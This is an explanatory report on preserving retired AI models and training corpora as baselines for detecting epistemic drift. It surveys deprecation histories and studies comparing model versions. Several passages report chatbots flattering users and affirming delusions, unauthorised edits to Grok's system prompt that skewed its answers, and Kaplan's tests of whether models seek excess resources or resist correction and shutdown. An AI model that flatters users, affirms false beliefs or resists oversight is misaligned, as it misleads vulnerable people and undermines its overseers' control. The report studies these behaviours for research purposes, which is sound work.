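# Preserving Retired AI Models and Training Corpora as Baselines for Detecting Epistemic Drift

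## What are retired models and training corpora, and why would anyone keep them?

A retired AI model is one that its developer no longer offers to the public. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to retire each model within a year or two of its release. For instance, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it on 5 January 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* (2026). A model's training corpus, the text it learned from, can also disappear if the owners of that text delete it or restrict access to it.

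Since about 2023, a few researchers, archivists and essayists have argued for keeping old models. One use for an old model or corpus would be as a baseline, a fixed reference point that people could use to measure change without assuming it was correct. If an old model still runs, people could check whether newer systems present different things as true, and whether new evidence or events explain the difference. A change that neither explains is called epistemic drift.

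### Weights, prompts and snapshots

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A very large set of numbers, called weights, determines those probabilities. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has about 405 billion of them. During training, a program has the model predict each next word in the training corpus and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The result is a base model, which simply continues whatever text it receives. Most developers then train the model further, often on human ratings of its answers, until it behaves like an assistant.

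A model's weights depend on both what the corpus contained and what the developer rewarded afterwards. Keeping the weights along with the corpus is useful because researchers need the weights to see how the model would have answered a question, and without the corpus it is hard to tell where the answer came from.

A model's weights alone also don't determine its answers. An operator usually adds a system prompt, which is text that tells the model how to behave, and chooses a "temperature", which sets how randomly the model picks each word. OpenAI's lawyers described both settings in a 2024 court filing, reprinted by HackerNoon as *OpenAI Provides a “Playground” for Developers to Experiment With*. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) shows how much the system prompt can matter. The researchers gave models the first 500 words of a human-written text to continue. Without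 a system prompt, chat models tended to summarise or analyse the passage instead, so the team added a short one asking for a continuation. For one part of the collection, they used a leaked copy of ChatGPT's system prompt to reproduce that product's manner. Anyone who wants to preserve "ChatGPT as it was in 2023" therefore needs the prompt as well as the weights.

A snapshot is a copy of a model or corpus that is left unchanged after a stated date. Developers often put the date in the name. For example, gpt-4-0613 is the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released on 13 June 2023.

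Only someone who has a model's weights can copy the model. Meta lets people download the weights of Llama, an open-weight model, so anyone with enough storage can keep them, and anyone with enough hardware can run them, whatever Meta does later. GPT-4 is a hosted model, which means the provider keeps the weights and users send text in and get text back through ChatGPT or an API, the interface that lets other programs send requests. Milička and colleagues used this difference to decide what to collect. With two exceptions, they skipped open-weight models, since an archive can store those whole and generate text from them years later. They spent their money on hosted models, which they had to sample while the provider was still serving them.

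### The life of GPT-3

GPT-3 is the obvious hosted model to follow from start to finish, because it was the first large language model to attract wide public interest and has since been retired. OpenAI posted the paper describing it on 28 May 2020 and opened the API in June. Developers could use base versions named ada, babbage, curie and davinci.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it was deprecating older models, meaning that it no longer recommended them and would withdraw them. Developers had six months to move. OpenAI wanted to make better use of its computing capacity, and 97% of API use of its GPT models had already shifted to a newer, chat-based interface. It retired the older models on 4 January 2024. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *Old models are already gone :(, it said January 4th!*, a user complained that they still needed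 GPT-3 for documentation tests.

A model's name can stay in use after the model is retired. OpenAI arranged for programs that requested davinci to switch automatically, from 4 January, to a new model called davinci-002. The programs' owners did not have to change any code and might not have noticed the switch. Developers who used text-davinci-003, another of the old models, had to edit their programs by hand. The manual arrangement is much better for anyone measuring change over time, because a broken program makes it obvious that the model has gone.

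The model davinci-002 is a different model from the original davinci. OpenAI's page *davinci-002* describes it as a replacement for the original base models and gives its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, as September 2021. (Milička and colleagues give June 2021 and list the model as discontinued in early 2025, although OpenAI's page lists a price for it.) The original GPT-3 cannot have learned from anything written after May 2020. The two models may well answer a question about the winter of 2020 differently simply because one corpus ran longer. An analyst who relied on the name would mistake this difference between models for a change in davinci.

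The substitution is harder to see in consumer products. ChatGPT launched in late 2022 on a version of GPT-3.5. By OpenAI's account, that model was gone from ChatGPT by early 2023, though the product kept its name. In August 2025 the company released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT on the same day. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that there was no deprecation period and that old conversations would reopen in whichever GPT-5 model OpenAI considered closest. A saved chat continued after the change could therefore contain answers from two models.

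Retirement can also be partial or temporary. GPT-4o, one of the models withdrawn that day, came back after users objected. OpenAI (2026) then announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with no change to the API at that time. Business customers kept access to it in their custom chatbots until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). GPT-3 also had more than one end date. Microsoft, which sold access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, set 14 June 2024 as the retirement date for its GPT-3 models, five months after OpenAI's shutdown (Microsoft, *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*). Until then, only customers with existing deployments could use them.

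Vale pointed out in the 2025 essay *AI Model History is Being Lost* that OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once nobody can use it, whereas Anthropic uses the word for models that existing users can still reach and calls the unreachable ones "retired". Anyone compiling withdrawal dates from company pages has to allow for this difference.

### Out of reach, or gone?

The Prague linguists missed GPT-3. They began building their collection in spring 2024, a few months after OpenAI's shutdown, and they wrote that the original model is "probably lost forever". (They call it davinci-001. OpenAI's name was plain davinci, and its list of retired models also includes a text-davinci-001, which is something else.)

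For an outside researcher, the phrase is close to the truth, but the evidence shows only a loss of access. OpenAI's notice covered which models customers could use and when. It did not mention the weights, which a company can keep after shutting down a service. When GPT-4 left ChatGPT in 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would keep its weights on "a special hard drive" for future historians, as quoted in TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. Neither statement covers GPT-3, and its retirement is not evidence of whether OpenAI still has the weights.

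OpenAI removed part of GPT-3's training corpus from its systems about eighteen months before it retired the model. That part consisted of two collections of books, Books1 and Books2. *OpenAI's proposed reply reveals more on Books 1 2 datasets* (2025), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, traces them to Library Genesis, an online library of pirated books. OpenAI stopped training on them in late 2021 and removed them in July 2022. Authors then sued over copyright, and early in the litigation OpenAI's lawyers said the company had deleted both datasets and had not yet located copies. In August 2025, after the public had lost access to GPT-3, OpenAI (2025) reported in a letter to the federal court in New York that it had recovered the versions used for the model and given them to the plaintiffs. Without the lawsuit, OpenAI might have had little reason to look for them.

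### What each purpose requires

People want old models kept for at least three purposes, and a file that serves one may be useless for another.

Comparing later systems with earlier ones requires an earlier model that still runs, so that researchers can ask it new questions, including ones nobody thought of while it was in service. Vale argues that researchers will discover characteristics in future models and want to know whether older ones shared them, which they can't test without the older models. The weights must come with the system prompt and settings, because otherwise a difference in answers could come from a difference in set-up. The training corpus supports the comparison by helping to show whether a changed answer goes back to changed source text. A well-documented model from the right year will often do, even if another model was more popular.

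Rerunning research requires the exact model version that the researchers used, together with their prompts, data and settings, though usually not the training corpus. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end support for Codex, a code-writing model used in a good deal of academic work. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, a post that week in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, explained that small changes in a model can have large effects on results. If a published finding fails to reappear on a newer model, nobody can tell whether the models differ or the original paper was wrong. OpenAI responded by letting researchers apply for access to Codex for a limited period, which would not help someone attempting a replication ten years later.

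A historian of the early 2020s will need the weights less than a record of what people saw: the answers, the interface, the system prompt and the dates on which one model replaced another. Much of this is ordinary text that outsiders can collect without the developer's help. AI Brown, the English half of the Prague project, is a careful example. Milička and colleagues took 500 samples of British writing from many genres and had 13 leading models continue each one twice, once at temperature 0, where the output is as close to deterministic as the provider allows, and once at temperature 1, where words are drawn in proportion to the model's probabilities. They archived the complete responses, including the probabilities of individual words where a provider disclosed them.

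The collection would still make a poor baseline for drift, because saved output is suited to the questions its collectors had in mind. The linguists told the chat models in their system prompt that the text did not need to be factually correct. That was sensible for a study of style, but it means the output can't be read as what a model presented as true.

### How the argument developed

The complaint about Codex concerned reproducibility, and the main remedy it proposed was for researchers to use openly available models from the start. *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2024), published in *Nature Communications* in November 2024, made a broader case. It called on developers and policymakers to find ways of withdrawing commercial models that respect developers' "reasonable interest in restricting access to outdated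 models" but also preserve the technology and allow research across versions. It did not ask companies to stop withdrawing models.

They proposed, as Vale quotes and summarises them, that developers should face no penalties for keeping old models available, and that a developer could bring a model back on request, at the requester's expense. Charging would also discourage frivolous or improper use. Alternatively, a public body or other third party could host many old models and spread the cost, or developers could release the weights openly.

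Vale found these ideas reasonable but didn't believe companies would adopt them. Some of the problems that lead a company to retire a model, such as reproducing copyrighted text or giving dangerous instructions, would also make an outsider want to examine it. The company gains little by keeping that evidence available. Charging for access would favour people with money, and a company could still turn away a journalist working on an exposé. Vale doubted that demand would support a third-party host. Open release would be best for preservation, but it might help competitors, and few people own hardware that could run the largest models. A reader replying to Vale on the forum LessWrong suggested a charitable foundation instead.

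The objection about incentives applies more strongly to public access than to storage. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* says the company retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available rise roughly in line with the number of models. It describes keeping the weights as a low-cost step. A developer could therefore store everything while making almost none of it available to the public, which would keep Johnson and Obradovich's on-request scheme possible without first settling who would pay for it.

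Vale had found no notable discussion of the subject besides Johnson and Obradovich's. One of Vale's reasons for keeping retired models bears directly on drift: once models disappear, third parties can no longer track biases and behaviour from one generation to the next.

Librarians and archivists took up the question at about the same time. Thomas Padilla published an article on it in *Inside Higher Ed* in April 2025. According to Wiegert's summary in *Preserving AI* (2025), Padilla warned that archivists know how to keep books, data and websites, but that AI systems change constantly and run where outsiders cannot see them, so future scholars may be unable to work out how AI shaped society.

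By 2026 there was more to preserve. Cohen (2026), in *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save*, considered research software in which a model searches databases, follows stored instructions and directs several AI agents at once. Cohen asked whether it is enough to name the model and save a transcript, or whether a library must keep the model too. Libraries' two established methods for preserving old software are emulating the machine it ran on and migrating it to newer formats. Cohen doubted that either would work for enormous models that change continually and that nobody outside the company can download, and thought that a scholar's set-up might be impossible to recreate in five years, let alone fifty. Even if a library had the weights, the model's answers would still vary. Cohen found that Claude returned a different list of articles each time for the same literature search, so a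 single saved answer is weak evidence of what a model would usually have said.

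## What is epistemic drift, and has it been observed?

The phrase "epistemic drift" dates from the 1980s and originally referred to scientists. Aant Elzinga, a theorist of science at the University of Gothenburg, used it to describe a change in how Swedish scientists judged research. They had mostly judged problems and results by standards internal to their field, such as peer review. As the state took a larger role in setting research agendas during the 1970s and 1980s, they gave more weight to whether the work served political, administrative or commercial goals. Epistemic drift in Elzinga's sense is a change in the standard for good research, which could happen in a field without anyone changing their mind about the facts.

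Lewandowsky and Garcia gave the phrase another meaning in January 2026, when they applied it to public debate in *The role of epistemic drift in online civic discourse about science*. They argue that politicians in Western democracies increasingly treat honesty as sincerity and rely less on evidence to settle what is true. They made one list of words typical of evidence-based talk, such as "determine" and "examine", and another of words typical of intuition, such as "feel" and "guess". A program scored 8 million speeches given in the US Congress between 1879 and 2022 by their similarity to each list. Evidence-based language peaked in the mid-1970s and has since declined in both parties. This is also a drift in standards, but it does not involve AI.

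Machine-learning researchers have used "concept drift" since the 1980s to mean that the pattern a model learned no longer fits new data. "Epistemic drift" is a recent term in AI with no settled meaning, and current papers on language models differ on what drifts. *Epistemic Destabilization* (Singh, 2025), a theoretical paper with no new data, uses "recursive drift" for machine-generated text that departs further from the facts each time people and models reuse it. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), drift is a change in how a model tends to behave. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a fact has "drifted" if it changed in the world after the model's training ended, while the model stayed the same.

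This report's working definition is narrower than any of these. Epistemic drift is a change over time in what AI systems or their source texts present as true or well supported, when new evidence or events do not explain the change. The words "present as" limit the definition to what people can observe in the text, not what a model believes. The condition about evidence and events is harder to apply, because someone has to look for an explanation and fail to find one. Any finding of drift is therefore provisional, because a document found later can overturn it.

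### Three changed answers

Suppose a researcher asks two models who the UK prime minister is. The model whose training text ends in early 2024 names Rishi Sunak, while the one with text from that autumn names Keir Starmer. This is not drift, because the general election of July 2024 fully explains the difference.

Even in this easy case, a model can name a former office-holder for two different reasons. The office may have changed hands after the model's training ended, or the model may simply have confused the holder with a predecessor. The answer looks the same either way. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* reports that a simple classifier using a model's internal activations can usually distinguish the two causes. Across six models it scored 0.96 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This test requires the model's weights, so an analyst with a saved copy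 of an old model could learn more about an old mistake than one with only a saved answer.

Changes in medical advice are harder to judge, because an analyst has to match the evidence to the exact question, including the country and the month. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, the panel whose screening recommendations most American doctors follow, advised women at average risk to have a mammogram every two years from the age of 50, and left earlier screening to individual choice. In April 2024 it lowered the starting age to 40. If an older model's answer for an American woman was 50 and a newer model's is 40, the revised guideline justifies the change. It doesn't justify the same change for a woman in England, where the health service sends its first invitations at around 50. The task force had also published a draft of the new advice in May 2023, so a model trained that summer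 might already have answered 40.

The third case is a contested historical claim, such as whether the atomic bombings were necessary to end the war with Japan. An older model might answer that historians disagree and set out both positions, while a newer model answers that the bombings ended the war and mentions in passing that some people have questioned this. If no new evidence has emerged and specialists are divided much as they were before, this change is epistemic drift. A change from the confident answer to the balanced one would also be drift under the same conditions.

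This sort of case most interests people who want to keep old models, but it is also the hardest to establish. Historians publish on the end of the Pacific war every year, so an analyst would have to show that none of the new work justified the change. A model may also reword its answer without changing the claim. "Historians disagree" and "the question remains debated" mean the same thing, while "the bombings ended the war" is a different claim. The analyst therefore has to compare claims and the confidence attached to them, using many answers from each model.

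### Updating, correction, ability and disposition

The American version of the mammogram example is a case of rational revision, because the answer changed in response to new evidence or official advice. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes this kind of revision from drift in people who talk to chatbots over many sessions. Users revise a belief if they change their minds after meeting new evidence, but drift if they do so because the chatbot kept nudging them. To tell the two apart, annotators received an "evidence log" listing any new factual information that came up in each session.

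Someone comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 one could likewise keep a dated log for every question, recording new trials, rulings, elections and retractions. The log would be more useful for some subjects than others. Myakala and colleagues classify health and product choices as topics where evidence can verify a change of view, unlike politics and personal values. The contested claims in the last example are closer to politics than to health.

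Corrections are a problem for the definition. Suppose an older model repeats the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and a newer one denies it. The evidence against the myth is decades old, so no *new* evidence explains the change, and it counts as drift under a literal reading of the definition. It makes more sense to call it a correction, provided the analyst can point to evidence that already existed and that the older answer contradicted. If the newer model repeated the myth instead, the change would be drift towards error. In both cases, comparing the models reveals only an unexplained difference, and someone has to consult outside sources to classify it.

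A change in ability can also look like a change of view. If a model gets worse at arithmetic, it will present many false sums as true, but the errors will spread across every task that needs arithmetic and will not favour any particular conclusion. An analyst can check which has happened by asking the model for the same fact in a form that takes less skill.

Disposition, in Kaplan's sense, covers a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction and shutdown. A model that begins to decline questions about abortion has changed its disposition, but its refusals are not evidence of what it would have presented as true if it had answered. Some changes are both a change in disposition and epistemic drift. For example, sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, is a disposition, and a model that becomes more sycophantic will present more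 of its users' false beliefs as true.

### Old does not mean true

The main objection to using old models as baselines is that they may be worse. An old model may have been trained on less data, made more mistakes and carried biases its developer later reduced. If researchers measure newer systems by their distance from it, improvements will appear as departures from the baseline, and readers may mistake the old model's errors for a standard that newer models fail to meet.

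There is good evidence that old models can be worse in ways that matter. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested how chatbots respond in stretches of real users' conversations, some of which involved violence or self-harm. GPT-5.4 discouraged violence 51% of the time and self-harm 70% of the time. The figures were 7% and 30% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and 7% and 17% for GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023.

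In the same tests, newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-4.1 came out about a year after GPT-4o and discouraged self-harm less often, 20% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model much newer than any of these, discouraged violence 4% of the time and self-harm 6% of the time. GPT-4o also showed delusional behaviour 18.4 percentage points more often than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, with an uncertainty range of about 15 to 22 points. One reason to keep several models from different years is that an analyst who had kept only GPT-4 Turbo would have seen a deterioration in 2024, while one who had kept only GPT-4o would see mostly improvement since.

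Newer models are not reliably closer to public opinion either. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave many models a survey based on Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which sorts moral judgements by the concerns behind them, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models relied on different foundations from a nationally representative human sample, and the gap was larger for more capable models. This gap isn't an error, because a survey can't establish which moral judgements are right.

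Comparing a new model with an old one can show where the answers differ, and perhaps roughly when they changed, but not which answer is better. If the models disagree about mammograms, a researcher knows to investigate that topic but can't assume the old answer was right. Judging between the answers requires evidence from outside both models. For the name of an office-holder, the official record is enough. For medical advice, the researcher needs the guidelines in force at the time of each model and the studies behind them. For a contested historical claim, specialists have to assess how the literature stood at both times, and they may disagree.

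Judging whether anyone is to blame also requires a record of how the change came about. The developer may have trained on different text, rewarded different answers or edited an instruction, and any of these could produce the same pair of answers.

The reply is limited because comparing a retired model with a current one can only show where they differ. If both learned the same falsehood from the same websites, they will agree, and the comparison will not reveal the error.

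### What comparisons over time have found

Researchers have repeatedly shown that AI systems' answers change between versions. They have much less often checked whether new evidence explains a change, as the definition of epistemic drift requires. Most published comparisons concern accuracy, values or safety, so they provide only indirect evidence about drift.

The best-known early comparison is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou posted in July 2023. They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both of which OpenAI still served under dated names. One task was to decide whether a number is prime. In the first draft, which used 500 primes, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4 also answered far fewer opinion survey questions,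 down from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June. The share of its programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%.

Within days, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, replied that the study had measured a change in GPT-4's behaviour, which many readers were mistaking for a loss of ability. Every number in the prime test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also tested composite numbers and concluded that the models were mostly guessing, and that GPT-4 had switched its usual guess between March and June. In the programming test, the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks for display, and Chen and colleagues ran the replies unedited, so the marks alone could make a correct program fail.

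The 2024 published version of the study used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% in March to 51% in June, and the researchers attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked. A model that gave the same answer to every question would score 50%, so the critics' account fits the June result well, but it fits the March result less well because 84% is too high for guessing.

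In the prime test, GPT-4 presented 17,077 as prime in March and composite in June. Whether a number is prime can't change, so no new evidence could explain the switch, and under a literal reading of the definition it counts as epistemic drift. But if only the model's default guess changed, the drift is trivial and doesn't show a change in what the model had learned about numbers. With a preserved model, analysts can check whether this is what happened, as Narayanan and Kapoor did while the March version was still available.

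Kaplan points out another strength of the study that readers tended to overlook. Chen and colleagues asked the same version the same questions twice and reported how often its answers differed (2.8% and 7.0%). A difference between versions means little unless it clearly exceeds these rates. Kaplan considers this the closest that published work on deployed models had come to a null test, which compares a model with itself.

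### Changes in values

Later studies compared models' values. Naser (2026), as summarised by Kaplan, traced changes in moral values across the released editions of 14 models. Comparing that many models can show whether a change is limited to one company's product or occurs across the industry. Kaplan objects that the study, like most of its kind, does not state the smallest change it could reliably detect, so small differences between editions are hard to interpret.

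*"Turning right"?* followed a single product more closely, giving several versions of ChatGPT the Political Compass Test more than 3,000 times in all. The test is a questionnaire that scores respondents from left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. Every version scored in the libertarian-left quadrant, but the newer ones were further to the right by a statistically significant margin. This is a measured change over time in what a system endorses, but the questionnaire mixes claims about how the world works with values, such as a preferred level of taxation, that no discovery could prove true. To show epistemic drift, researchers would have to separate out the factual propositions and check whether the evidence on them had changed.

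Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of models from each of four families, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. The models are open-weight, so other researchers can repeat the tests. Each of the twelve models took five benchmarks related to trustworthiness, with three wordings of the prompt for each, making 180 evaluations and 36,000 decisions. The average change between generations was well above what would be expected from chance alone, and *The Moving Target* reports that the result held when any one benchmark or family was removed. The researchers also object that developers quote trust scores in their documentation without saying when they were measured, and that people go on using those scores for later models. The study shows that an undated score is a bad baseline, although it is unsurprising that generations differ.

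### Changes within weeks

All these comparisons span months or years. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) covers 25 days in the weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The researchers had chatbots score presidential actions and proposed reforms repeatedly. Their measure of drift is the average distance between a score that a model gives an item on one day and a score it gives the same item $d$ days later. With two runs a day, each pair of days supplies four distances:

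$$D(d) = \frac{1}{|T_d|} \sum_{t \in T_d} \left( \frac{1}{4} \sum_{i=1}^{2} \sum_{j=1}^{2} \left| s_{t+d,\,i} - s_{t,\,j} \right| \right)$$

Here $s_{t,j}$ is the score from run $j$ on day $t$, and $T_d$ is the set of starting days that have a matching day $d$ days later.

This distance is above zero even for a model that never changes, because a chatbot scores the same item differently from run to run. Drift is better measured by how much the distance grows over time. As the gap between runs increased from one day to 25, the distance grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points for presidential actions, and by less or not at all for reforms. At 25 days, the total distance for Gemini, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus was 0.46 to 0.62 points, so most of it was already present after one day. On the same day, those models differed from other models by 0.67 to 0.88 points, though the two Opus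 settings differed from each other by only 0.38.

Choosing a different chatbot therefore made more difference than waiting three and a half weeks, except with Mistral, whose drift reached 1.0 after a change of system. A minority of items also moved much more than the averages suggest. For a quarter of the presidential actions, scores 25 days apart differed by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points, or 1.15 for Mistral. Events in an election campaign might reasonably change a judgement of a president, and the researchers note that the period may have amplified the drift. An analyst would have to examine those items one by one before calling any of the drift epistemic.

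Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a much larger change over two months. They sent messages to a single model name, gpt-5-chat-latest, through OpenRouter's API, which relays requests to many developers' models. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas for 20 turns. Graders checked each reply for four harmful behaviours, including flattering the user and treating a delusional premise as true, and four helpful ones, including pushing back and suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

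In early October 2025, the team ran conversations with the model using 14 opening prompts from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark, and compared them with conversations the benchmark's creator had run from the same prompts in mid-August. GPT-5 graded both sets. The August replies contained roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, but by October helpful behaviour exceeded harmful behaviour by a similar factor. GPT-4o, tested through the API in the same two periods, hardly changed. This makes a fault in the simulated user or the grader a less likely explanation, because it would probably have shifted GPT-4o's scores as well.

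The reversal looks less extreme in the human grades. Two research assistants also graded the October conversations, and their average scores were 5.05 for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. They didn't agree closely (their overall scores had a correlation of 0.52), and 14 conversations is a small sample. No one graded the August conversations by hand, so the estimated size of the change depends on the machine grader, though the direction of the change seems secure.

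Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that benchmarking for safety and policy is "practically for naught" if the deployed system can differ the next day. According to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-5-chat-latest points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently using, so the company never promised that it would stay fixed. The experiment is strong evidence against using such a name as a baseline, but it has no bearing on whether dated snapshots change.

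Of these studies, this one also comes closest to showing epistemic drift with practical consequences, because one of the behaviours it graded was treating a delusion as true. No new evidence about weather control or secret vaccine programmes appeared between August and October. But the change was for the better, and the likely cause was a company's response to lawsuits and bad publicity about chatbots that encouraged delusions. As with the Great Wall example, the epistemic part of the change was a correction, and the rest was a change in disposition.

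### Same weights, different answers

A company can change a model's answers without replacing the model. This happened three times in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and xAI itself gave the explanation each time.

In February, users who asked Grok who spread the most misinformation found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed on X that an employee had added the instruction without approval and that the company had removed it. While this sentence or two of text was in the prompt, Grok could present a different answer as well supported even though the evidence was the same as the week before. Of the examples here, this one best fits the definition of epistemic drift.

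In May, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said that on 14 May someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then started publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. In July the account posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot. The update was live for about 16 hours, and xAI described it as independent of the underlying language model.

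Grok was then a hosted model, so outsiders must rely on xAI's statement that the weights stayed the same. If xAI is right, an archive of Grok's weights from the first half of 2025 would contain no trace of the February or May episode. The archive would also need the prompts and the hours when each was live.

A model's measured behaviour also depends on how people access it. In October 2025 Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o both on the ChatGPT website and through the API, using the model name that OpenAI provides for evaluating the website's model. Harmful behaviour scored 7.40 per turn on the website and 12.70 through the API, and the website version suggested outside help about 40 times as often. Hidden instructions, safety filters or further training could each produce such a gap, but the researchers could not tell which did. Most audits use the API because it is cheaper, while most of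 the public uses the website. A researcher who compared an API test from one year with a website test from the next could easily mistake a difference between interfaces for drift.

Someone with a model's weights and the original prompt can still miss a change if a setting differs. Kaplan trained copies of a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice in which a varying share was subtly harmful, then tested whether they would act in their own interest or comply with dangerous requests. With step-by-step reasoning on, copies trained on up to 75% harmful advice behaved like copies trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same copies behaved steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. Kaplan induced the change deliberately and tested dispositions, so the experiment doesn't show that factual answers from commercial models depend on the reasoning setting in the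 same way, but it is a good reason to record that setting with every archived answer.

### Do changed answers change what people believe?

The evidence that AI systems' answers change is much stronger than the evidence that these changes alter public belief. The two claims are easy to confuse because so many people use the systems. In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. That figure measures how many people a changed answer could reach, not how many would notice, believe or remember it.

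Experiments show that talking to or writing with a model can change people's views. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and both their essays and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side.

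Both experiments used a model deliberately steered toward one conclusion, and both measured the effect soon after the conversation or on its topic. A new version of a chatbot usually changes many answers slightly and in different directions, and its users also read the news and talk to their friends. It is reasonable to infer that a consistent slant on one question could change some users' views, but any estimate of its effect on a whole population would be a guess.

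Two other studies address related but different questions. Lewandowsky and Garcia describe an experiment in which people matched the style of the invented tweets they answered. Participants wrote more sincerely in reply to appeals to sincerity and used more facts in reply to evidence. This is causal evidence about how people write, but the experiment did not involve a chatbot. Myakala and colleagues modelled users whose views shift over 10 to 50 sessions, but they scripted these users. Annotators wrote 960 of the 2,400 conversation histories, and a language model generated the other 1,440. The benchmark tests how well chatbots keep track of a changing opinion and does not measure opinion change in real people.

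Press reports and court filings describe individuals whose delusions grew over long exchanges with a chatbot, and a few of these cases ended in death. The cases are serious, but the reports can't show how common the effect is or whether a particular chatbot version caused it. Kirgis and colleagues, who cite many of the reports, write that little is clear about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users, and less about how they affect beliefs.

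A direct test would survey the same people before and after a change of model. OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 would have been a good opportunity, because the answers that a very large number of users received changed on a known date, and users of rival chatbots could have served as a comparison group. But researchers would have needed to survey both groups beforehand on topics where the two models differed, and OpenAI withdrew the old models without notice.

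## How can a preserved model be used to test for drift?

Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions of GPT-4 only because OpenAI was still serving both. A researcher who holds the old model's weights doesn't depend on the provider. A careful comparison with a newer model would go roughly as follows:

1. Fix the test battery. Write down the questions, the possible answers and the rule for counting a change before looking at any results.
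2. Restore the old model, and check that it still answers as it did in service.
3. Match the prompts and settings, including the system prompt, the temperature, any step-by-step reasoning and access to web search.
4. Put every question to both models several times.
5. Score all the answers, old and new, with one frozen method.
6. Run a null test by comparing each model with itself.
7. Estimate how much the answers changed, and how large a change the test could have missed.
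8. Look for new evidence or events that could explain each change.

Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, usually to check whether a cheaper or retrained version of a model is as good as the original. To test for drift, they also have to find the causes, which depends more on reading and judgement than on statistics.

Matching the settings also takes judgement, because an older model may have no reasoning mode and a base model has no separate place for a system prompt. Two comparisons are useful. In the first, both models receive the same plain prompt with web search off, so that any difference comes from the models. In the second, each model runs as the public used it, with its own system prompt and default settings. A difference that appears only in the second comparison comes from the product built around the model, such as its system prompt.

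### A test with changes of known size

Kaplan's October 2026 study of disposition drift is the most detailed guide to the middle steps. Kaplan altered copies of two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, by a known amount and checked how much of the alteration a set of questions would detect. The study did not compare an old commercial model with its successor.

Each copy was trained on 6,000 medical questions with answers, and the dose was the share of harmful answers among them. The reference was a copy trained only on correct answers. Any further training can change a model, so comparing the copies trained on harmful answers with the untouched original would have mixed the effect of the harmful answers with the effect of further training.

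The test questions covered three dispositions: whether the model seeks more resources or access than its task needs, whether it accepts correction and shutdown, and whether it refuses harmful requests. For each of the first two, Kaplan used 30 questions, each in six wordings, for a total of 180 prompts. Every copy answered the same prompts, so a confusing question would affect both sides of a comparison. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, then labelled each reply as aligned or not, using categories Kaplan had set for each question.

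For the null test, every copy answered every prompt twice. On the resource questions, two runs of the same copy typically differed by about 3 percentage points, in either direction. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 tests, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness rather than the labelling, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better labeller.

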